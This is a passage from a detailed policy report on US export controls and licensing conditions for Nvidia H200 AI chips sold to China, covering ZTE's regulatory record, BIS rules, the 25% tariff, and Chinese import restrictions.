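Later measures closed most of that gap. In March 2021, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026), the regulator published its first "Covered List" of equipment that poses a security risk, which included ZTE and four other companies. Congress then required the FCC to stop approving equipment on the list, and the FCC adopted rules to do so in November 2022. Phones, routers and base stations need FCC approval to be sold in the United States, so ZTE could no longer bring new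 models to market there, though models already approved could stay on sale.

In October 2025 the FCC extended the ban to other companies' devices that contain certain components from companies on the list, and it created a procedure for restricting models it had already approved.

The most recent action against ZTE concerns a filing that the FCC says was incomplete. Companies on the Covered List had until 8 March 2023 to name every subsidiary and affiliate that makes the restricted equipment, and ZTE filed on that day. In 2025 the FCC asked for a complete list of ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates, compared it with company profiles and other public sources, and concluded that ZTE had left some equipment makers out of its 2023 filing. On 27 August 2026 it proposed a penalty of $188,491, equal to about five minutes of ZTE's revenue. The FCC has so far found only an "apparent" violation.

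### The bribery investigation

The most expensive open matter is a bribery investigation unrelated to exports. *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, Reuters, 10 December 2025) reported that the Justice Department had moved ahead in 2025 with an investigation of ZTE under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits paying foreign officials to win business. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the allegations were years old and concerned South America and other regions. Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025) focuses on Venezuela.

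The sources expected ZTE to pay more than $1 billion to settle, and one thought the sum could reach $2 billion or more, based partly on what ZTE allegedly gained from corrupt contracts. They also told Reuters that any settlement would need the Chinese government's approval. That gives Beijing a say in the timing and makes it harder to separate the case from other US-China disputes.

ZTE's shares fell sharply on the news. The next day the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was in "ongoing communications" with the Justice Department and would defend its rights (Rubenfeld, 2025, *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*). Neither side appears to have announced a settlement by early December 2026.

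A payment of $1 billion would hurt ZTE but probably not threaten its survival. It would be about two and a half times the company's net profit of roughly $400 million for the first half of 2026. ZTE also reported that its operations used slightly more cash than they generated in those six months. But its shareholders' equity was 77 billion yuan, or more than $11 billion.

Bribery does not violate export rules, so a settlement would not by itself give BIS grounds to activate the denial order. BIS would have grounds if investigators found that the same contracts had involved illegal exports during the probation.

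### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published on 10 June, lists neither ZTE nor ZTE Kangxun. ZTE is also not among the ten companies the department removed, so it was not on the previous list, from January 2025, either. The new list includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

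ZTE therefore avoids the direct consequences of a listing, mainly a ban on Defense Department contracts that took effect on 30 June 2026. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026) expects the ban's immediate effect to be limited and points to possible restrictions under other national security rules.

ZTE's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has no military ties. The department's criteria are broad. It listed Quectel, which makes wireless modules, solely for an indirect affiliation with China's industry ministry, and the battery maker CALB for its links to the agency that oversees state-owned companies. ZTE might seem to qualify on similar grounds because the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation indirectly owns part of it. Two of that group's subsidiaries, the drone maker Aerospace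 CH UAV and the satellite company China SpaceSat, are on the list. The group itself is not, although the similarly named China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation is. The department did not explain why it left companies out. It must update the list at least once a year.

### What a licensing officer could weigh

None of these measures by itself forbids a licensed chip sale to ZTE, but BIS can consider the facts behind them when it judges how reliable the buyer is.

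ZTE's export record is the most relevant, and an officer could use it to argue for or against approval. The coordinator and the threat of a new ban give ZTE unusually strong reasons to comply. But ZTE lied to US agencies while they were investigating it, and again while under a suspended ban. The safeguards are much stronger now, so there is a reasonable case for approval, but an officer would have to consider what happens to the chips after June 2028.

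The visa ruling and the bribery investigation both bear on whether ZTE's managers control their staff and deal honestly with governments. The ruling deserves some weight because a judge made a finding, though the conduct is old and did not involve controlled goods. The bribery allegations are unproven, and an officer might reasonably ask what the Justice Department has found before relying on ZTE's assurances.

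Section 889 and the FCC's bans address the risk that ZTE's equipment could expose American networks to spying or disruption. They are weak evidence of what ZTE would do with an AI chip in China, although a Defense Department reviewer could cite the same worry about the Chinese government's influence over the company. The FCC's complaint about undisclosed affiliates is more relevant, because a seller of H200s also has to know which companies belong to the buyer. The FCC made that complaint six weeks after Reuters reported the approval, too late to affect the original decision, but BIS can revise a licence at any time.

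## How the H200 went from banned to permitted, 2022 to 2025

The limits that kept the H200 out of China were already in force when Nvidia began shipping the chip in 2024. The Biden administration had written them in 2022 and 2023 to keep computing power away from China's military. Donald Trump's second administration tightened them in April 2025 and relaxed them that summer. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

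### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to send its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) replaced that instruction with a general rule for all companies. The rule covered any chip that met both of these tests:

- It could exchange data with other processors at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
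- It scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP).

The A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, scores 4,992, just above the limit. The data-transfer test was there because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow transfers leave chips idle until they receive one another's results.

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military planning, and that the Chinese authorities were using AI to monitor citizens without regard for their rights. It therefore set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. In the part of the rule on chipmaking, BIS also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and defence industry, made it harder to tell which goods were meant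 for military use. This argument supports restricting exports to the whole country rather than only to particular customers.

Nvidia soon found a way around the rule. It sold China the A800 and H800, which had nearly all the computing power of the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips, so they failed the data-transfer test and needed no licence. BIS concluded that such chips were almost as good for training AI models, and in October 2023 it rewrote the limits. It dropped the data-transfer test, as the National Law Review (2023) explained, and added one for performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Under the new rule in the Federal Register, a data-centre chip fell into the top tier of control if it had either:

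- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The density test stopped buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining many small ones. BIS also created a lower tier for weaker chips, which sellers could ship to China after notifying the agency and giving it 25 days to object. That tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

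The H200 is far above the top limit. Its links to other chips are also fast enough that the 2022 rule would have covered it. The 2023 rule kept the presumption of denial for China and also applied it to companies headquartered there, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

### The H20

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay just under the new limits. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the start of the lower tier. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, also slightly too low for the limits to apply. Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or even a notification.

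The export limits applied to computing power but not to memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 85% less computing power than the H200, but a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, against the H200's 4.8. This made the H20 poor for training large models but good for inference.

The H20 sold well. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the US government intervened.

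### The April 2025 restriction

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had not covered these features. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia (2025), they cited the risk that someone would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

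The government granted no H20 licences for about three months, so the licence requirement, though not formally a ban, had the same effect on sales. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it no longer expected to sell.

In May 2025 the administration announced that it would rescind a Biden rule from January that would have required licences for the H200 worldwide. But its policy on China that spring was stricter than Biden's had been.

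### The 15% arrangement

That policy lasted until July, when the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again. Fortune (2025) described the reversal as part of a truce in the trade war with China. In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales, a condition with little precedent in US export control.

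The government never put this condition into a regulation. Nvidia said officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, told investors in late August that the government had not published a rule. The condition also raised an obvious legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports.

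The payment also does nothing to address the reason for the April restriction, which was the risk that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The licences could reduce that risk because they let BIS choose the buyers, but BIS could have done that without asking for money. The arrangement makes more sense as a price for access to the Chinese market, agreed while the two governments were bargaining over trade.

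The US government granted the licences in August, and they led to about $60 million in H20 revenue, according to Nvidia's annual report. That was little more than 1% of Nvidia's H20 sales in the few weeks before the restriction. A 15% share would be about $9 million.

### China's response to the H20

Sales were low largely because the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy the chip. After members of Congress proposed requiring security features in American AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 already had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said it did not. The government also encouraged customers to choose Chinese suppliers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre chips, including those Nvidia had weakened to meet US limits. By December, IFP was describing this as an import ban on the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another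 weakened chip.

A Chinese agency endorsed standards for data centres that compare a chip's computing power with its electricity use and memory bandwidth. The H20 would probably do badly on these, because Nvidia had cut its computing power and kept its memory fast. On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to the finding, Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that US law required.

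A wish to build up Chinese chipmakers explains why the Chinese government refused the H20 and then restricted imports of the H200 in 2026, though it may not have been the only motive. McGuire (2025), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the H20 refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire reasoned that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would help them, so the government must have been holding out for something better. The United States did offer a much better chip within months, which is consistent with this view, but a government that had only been bargaining for stronger chips would have had little reason to restrict the H200 as well.

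### The approach to the December decision

By the autumn of 2025 Nvidia had no data-centre chip that both the US and Chinese governments would accept. It hoped to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation with about half the computing power of the best model. Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. In November he declined to allow the sale, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips, and the H200 became the alternative.

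Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, had lobbied for months to reopen the Chinese market, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia argued that shutting it out of China helped its competitors build their own base of customers and software developers, and that those competitors would then challenge it in other countries. The company also had a lot of money at stake, since China had provided 20% to 25% of its revenue before the controls, by McGuire's figures.

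The argument seems to have persuaded at least some officials. McGuire, who disagrees with it, wrote that the administration acted partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. The effect of Huang's lobbying is harder to judge, because officials who already worried about Huawei might have made the same decision without him.

In late November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H200 decision was with the president, according to Williams in *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Trump discussed it with advisers for weeks.

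Xi's role is less clear. Trump wrote that he had "informed" Xi of the decision and that Xi "responded positively", which suggests a courtesy more than a bargain, but Reuters later said the two governments had negotiated the licensing arrangement. Either way, Xi's reported reaction did not commit China to letting the chips in.

### The announcement of 8 December 2025

Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, broke the news, and Trump confirmed it the same day on his social network, Truth Social. The announcement had these terms:

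- Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security.
- The US government would receive 25%.
- The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers.
- Blackwell chips, and the Rubin generation due to follow them, were not part of the deal.

Trump's post gave the payment as "$25%", which a White House official confirmed meant 25%, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell or how a customer would qualify, and the Commerce Department was still working out the details. The government later arranged to collect the payment as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

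TPP shows how large a step this was:

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Position after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 1 | Licence required since April 2025, some granted |
| H200 | 15,832 | 6.7 | Sales promised to approved customers |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 60,000 | 25 | Excluded |

The H200's score is 3.3 times the main limit of 4,800. Critics often cite a larger multiple, such as IFP's figure of almost ten times the threshold. That figure is correct if the threshold is 1,600, the lowest TPP at which a very dense chip falls under the top tier. The H200 also had a higher TPP than every Chinese AI chip then on the market, according to a Bernstein Research report cited by the South China Morning Post.

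The gap between the H200 and Blackwell is probably smaller in practice than in the table's scores. The GB300's score is for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 cannot do and AI companies were not yet using widely for training. At 8 bits, the GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as the H200. The H200's advantage over the H20 is very large for training but much smaller for inference limited by memory bandwidth, because the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's bandwidth.

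Trump's stated reasons were to protect national security, create American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI. He added that Nvidia's American customers were already moving on to Blackwell. On this view, the United States can safely sell China a chip as long as its own companies have a better one. The Biden rules instead kept the limit at about the level of a 2020 chip while Nvidia's products improved, so the gap between what Americans and Chinese could buy grew with each generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which announced the rule change that followed in January, quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Supporters and critics still disagree about whether the H200 is old enough to sell to China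 safely.

Selling to "approved customers" was a second break with the earlier policy. It depends on US officials being able to identify Chinese companies that will keep the chips away from the military, which BIS had described in 2022 as increasingly difficult. Much of the later argument about ZTE is about whether officials can do this.

The announcement did not change any regulation. BIS still had to review H200 applications with a presumption of denial until the new rule took effect in January. It was also uncertain whether anyone in China would be free to buy the chips. *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) noted on the day of the announcement that the Chinese government had told its companies not to use American technology.

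## The January 2026 rule and its conditions

On 13 January 2026, five weeks after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, BIS issued a rule allowing such sales. The rule took effect two days later without a public comment period, which US export law permits. Sellers still need a licence, but BIS now reviews qualifying applications case by case instead of with a presumption of denial. To qualify, the seller must make a long list of certifications about its supply, its customer and the chips.

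### What changed in law

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application gets case-by-case review if it meets all of these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000.
- Its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- The seller exports it from the United States.
- The end-user is located in China or Macau.
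- The seller provides the required certifications.

If an application does not meet all of these conditions, the presumption of denial still applies. Even if it meets them all, BIS and the other departments can refuse a licence. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

BIS lets a seller apply without every certification if it commits to submitting the missing ones before the chips leave the United States. BIS can therefore approve a sale before any laboratory has tested the chips, so a count of approved licences does not show how many sales had met all the conditions. The seller must already have a customer when it applies, because the August 2026 version of the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a purchase order or similar contract with every application for AI chips, although the order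 can be conditional on approval.

### The two limits

The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fall below the limits. The makers' specifications confirm this, and they show that the MI325X only just fits:

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
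| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's MI325X is 81 points, or 0.4%, below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS did not explain how it chose that limit, but a limit of about 16,000 would have been enough to include the H200, so BIS probably set it higher to include the MI325X as well. The GB300 is far over both limits, and even at 8-bit precision its TPP would be about 40,000.

BIS defined memory bandwidth broadly to stop designers from working around the limit. All traffic between a chip and its memory counts, wherever the memory sits, unless the designer has already counted it as part of the chip's links to other devices. The rule doesn't limit the speed of those links, but the seller must report it, along with the chip's memory capacity and peak power use. In 2022, link speed was one of the two tests for whether a chip needed a licence.

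According to BIS's summary, the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026, so a new chip designed for China with a TPP of 20,999 would not qualify. The regulation itself does not repeat that condition, but its volume limit depends on US sales, which has much the same effect.

### Protecting American buyers

Sellers have to certify that exports to China will not delay orders from American customers. The certification covers existing and new US orders for any of the seller's advanced chips, not just the model it is exporting. If shipping H200s to China would delay an American order for Blackwell chips, Nvidia would have to hold the H200s back. Normal lead times do not count as delays.

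The seller must also certify that it is not diverting any foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips but pays the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make them. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so capacity that produces one could probably produce the other.

How strict this is depends on how BIS reads "otherwise". On a literal reading, Nvidia could order almost no new H200s for China while American demand for Blackwell exceeded supply. It could still sell chips it already had in stock, or have new ones made with capacity it would not have booked for American customers. Shortages of memory chips or packaging can also hold up production of AI chips. The rule does not mention either, but the ban on delaying US orders should cover those shortages indirectly.

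### The 50% limit on volume

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS counts in total TPP, from the chip's US launch to the date of the application. Suppose Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers:

US shipments: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP

Limit for China and Macau: 15.832 billion ÷ 2 = 7.916 billion TPP

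H200s allowed: 7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000

For a single model, the TPP cancels out, so the limit is half the number of chips sold in the US. It applies to all Chinese buyers together. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s in the US and already exported 300,000 to China, a new application could cover at most 200,000 more. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that officials were also discussing a limit for each company. For ten companies to buy 75,000 each, Nvidia would have to sell at least 1.5 million H200s in the US.

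BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The 50% limit does this only roughly. It is based on all American purchases since 2024, so Chinese companies could receive in one year half of what American companies had bought over several years. The MI325X also has a separate allowance based on its own US sales. But the calculation excludes the large number of Blackwell chips in the United States, so the limit would let China buy less than half as much American computing power as the United States has.

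The limit also discourages chips made specially for China. The H20 is well below both performance limits, but Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers and has no US sales of it, so its export allowance, set at half of US sales, would be zero. Nvidia could not easily avoid this by selling a modified chip as an H200, because the seller must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

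### Who may use the chips

The seller must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or belong to certain groups under US sanctions.

The definition of a military user covers the armed forces, the national police and any organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses. Whether a company like ZTE meets it depends on what the company does, not on whether a state aerospace group owns part of it. ZTE has been off the Entity List since 2017, so the Entity List part of the certification would not exclude it. The rule also does not exclude companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. BIS approved sales to two of them, Alibaba and Tencent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian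 Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Most of the remaining conditions concern people who use the chips without possessing them. A cloud company rents out computing time over the internet, so a military laboratory could train a model on H200s in someone else's data centre. To prevent this, the seller must obtain several things from the company that receives the chips:

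- a description of its know-your-customer checks, which are the checks a company makes on who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the service
- a list of intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Belarus, or that have a parent company there
- a description of the physical security at its site

A Chinese cloud company's list of remote users could include almost every customer that would rent the chips, and it would be out of date as soon as a new customer signed up.

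Cloud companies face two further conditions on models and algorithms trained on the chips. They may not transfer a model's weights to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees, and they may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm. BIS evidently wanted to stop a company from training a model legally and then handing it to the army.

These two conditions cover a wide range of activity if BIS applies them literally. Alibaba, for example, runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. If it published a model trained on licensed H200s, an unlimited number of people could obtain the weights, and no application could name them all. The rule makes no exception for open publication.

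The rule sets no minimum standard for know-your-customer checks. BIS's introduction calls the checks "rigorous", but the regulation only requires the seller to obtain a description of them and pass it on. BIS therefore had to settle the details in individual licences, and Nvidia objected to the terms BIS proposed.

### Testing and the 25% tariff

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States, with no Chinese parent company and no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

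The testing guards against a seller shipping a better chip than the one the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed. That could happen in principle, but Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications, thousands of customers use the chip, and a laboratory in Taiwan could measure its performance just as well. BIS also announced that the tests would verify the product's "security", but the regulation requires laboratories to check only technical capabilities such as computing power and memory.

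The requirement to test in the United States makes more sense as a way to collect the 25% that Trump had promised the government. On 14 January, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump signed the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the H200 and MI325X among the chips covered. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

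The two measures work together like this:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it to the United States, because only exports from there qualify for case-by-case review and the laboratory has to test it there.
3. Nvidia pays the tariff on import. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains, foreign-made chips have to go through this step before a licensed export.
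4. The laboratory tests a sample, and Nvidia sends BIS the results.
5. Nvidia ships the chips to China.

The tariff would be $7,500 on an H200 with a declared value of $30,000, or $562.5 million on 75,000 such chips. The tariff is based on the value declared at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, so the government does not necessarily get 25% of Nvidia's revenue from the sale.

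Two rules make the duty harder to recover or avoid. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation does not allow this for these chips. Companies can also normally avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which counts as outside US customs territory, but BIS requires the testing to take place inside that territory, which seems to rule this out.

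American buyers pay almost none of this tariff, because the proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the imports still covered as a narrow set not intended for use in the United States. In practice, these are mainly chips on their way to another country.

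The government had good legal reasons to collect the money indirectly, through an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so a direct charge on sales to China would have risked breaking both. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff also gives the payment a published legal basis, which the 15% arrangement for the H20 never had.

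The tariff could still be challenged in court. Trump justified it by citing US dependence on foreign chips, but an H200 that enters only for testing and then leaves does not increase that dependence. An importer could argue that the tariff is an export tax collected earlier, when the chips enter the country. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo, ruling that it was a tax even though the government called it a fee. The government could reply that it collects this tariff on a real import, before any export. Nvidia would be an obvious challenger, but it had spent months lobbying for the sales and had little to gain from attacking their terms.

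### Chinese companies outside China

The easier review applies only to chips shipped directly from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial, even for chips the company might receive in Beijing. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said June's US guidance on such overseas units clarified existing limits rather than adding new ones.

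BIS gave no reason for treating the two locations differently. The distinction is odd if the main worry is misuse, because US officials could probably inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China. It would make more sense as a way to stop Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete abroad.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries and transfers within China also stay under the presumption of denial. The limit on transfers matters for ZTE Kangxun, which buys parts for the rest of its group. If ZTE Kangxun bought H200s under a licence that named ZTE as the user, ZTE would need new permission to sell a server containing them to another Chinese company, and BIS would normally refuse.

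### Nvidia's objections

Within about a week of the rule taking effect, the US government said it would approve a licence for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. By 4 February Nvidia had not accepted the terms, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Standard as *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. The main disagreement was over the know-your-customer requirement, which officials had drafted to keep the chips away from China's military. Nvidia was also negotiating over licences for other Chinese companies.

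Such negotiation is a normal part of licensing. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the department first agrees on proposed conditions with the other agencies and may then ask the applicant whether it can accept them. Any changes the applicant suggests go back to the agencies for approval.

Nvidia denied that know-your-customer checks were the problem. It said it was an intermediary that could not accept or reject conditions on its own, because its customers would have to follow them. It also said the terms had to be "commercially practical" or buyers would turn to foreign suppliers. Nvidia had an interest in weaker terms, but its argument has some merit. As the licence holder, it would be responsible to BIS for information about its customers' customers, most of whom it would never deal with. A Chinese cloud company might also refuse to give its client list to an American supplier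 that had to pass it to the US government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that the terms were detailed and not negotiable, and that his department had worked them out with the State Department (Lahiri, 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*).

The dispute ended with BIS issuing licences. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* later listed ByteDance among the approved buyers. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals, which cover Nvidia and AMD chips, to between December 2025 and May 2026. It is unclear whether BIS softened the know-your-customer terms or Nvidia and its customers accepted them. Lutnick's statement suggests that Nvidia gave way, but he had reason to sound firm either way.

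### What BIS can check

BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. How well it can do so varies a great deal:

| Condition | Main evidence | How far BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Independent laboratory test | Well, before export |
| 50% limit | Sales and export records | Well |
| No delay to US orders | Seller's order data | Partly, since American customers can complain |
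| No diversion of foundry capacity | Seller's statement | Poorly |
| No barred party to the sale | Names and ownership records | Partly |
| Chips stay at the stated site | Inspection in China | Partly, if the Chinese government cooperates |
| No barred remote users | Buyer's customer records | Poorly |
| No transfer of trained models | Buyer's promise | Hardly at all |

BIS can best check the conditions about commerce and hardware. Exporters have to report each shipment to the government, so BIS can count the chips that go to China. BIS relies on Nvidia for the number sold in the United States, but an auditor could examine Nvidia's invoices. The foundry capacity condition is harder to check, because BIS would have to know what TSMC would have made if Nvidia had not ordered H200s.

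The conditions meant to keep the chips from China's military are much weaker. BIS can compare a buyer's name with the Entity List, but this does little to catch a company that hides its owners. In November, Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm. Checks also take time, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who described pressure from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to speed up approvals.

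After delivery, an inspector could count the H200s in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the export records. This would reveal missing chips, but not who had used the rest. The chips keep no lasting record of the models they have trained, so the inspector would need the operator's own logs, and an operator hiding a military customer could alter the logs or list the customer under a false name. Anyone can copy a trained model's files in minutes without leaving a trace on the hardware.

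BIS relies on the Chinese buyer's word on these points, passed on by Nvidia. The penalties fall mainly on Nvidia, which could lose its licence over a false statement but has few ways to detect one. The published rule does not require regular reports after delivery, though BIS can require them in an individual licence.

Unlike the other possible buyers, ZTE already has an outside supervisor, the compliance coordinator whom BIS appointed under the 2018 settlement. He could ask ZTE for logs that an ordinary inspector might never see. He would have much less power over a customer that rented computing time from ZTE, and none over a model once it had left the company.

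## Licences without deliveries, January to early July 2026

To sell an H200 in China, Nvidia needed a US licence, and its customer needed the Chinese government's permission to buy and import the chip. For most of the first half of 2026, the Chinese government did not give that permission. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but none had received a chip. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity trivial. Larger deliveries, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent, became public only in August (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*).

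Each government set its own limit on how many chips a company could import, and the lower limit applied. If BIS allowed a company 75,000 chips and Chinese officials allowed it 20,000, the company could import 20,000. Either government could also hold up a sale by not answering. The US procedure also involved the Chinese government, whose Ministry of Commerce issues the end-user statement.

### A refusal at customs and a conditional approval

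By December 2025 Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to sources cited in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, so weak demand does not explain the lack of deliveries. Some of the orders were probably precautionary, since a company that expects rationing has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

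Chinese officials began holding the orders back before the US rule came out. In the week of 7 January they asked some companies to halt H200 orders and were considering whether to make companies buy Chinese AI chips as well, according to Reuters' *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. The next day Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) described a plan to allow some purchases for commercial use but bar the H200 from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises.

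Those exclusions could matter a great deal to ZTE. Its main customers are telephone and internet carriers, and China's three largest carriers are state-owned companies that run critical infrastructure. ZTE itself is a borderline case because it is partly state-owned.

On 13 January, the day BIS issued its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week the customs authorities told customs agents, who clear goods through the border for importers, that the chip could not enter China. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary. Reuters could not determine whether it covered existing orders. According to The Information, officials told some companies they would approve purchases only in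 special circumstances, such as for university research labs.

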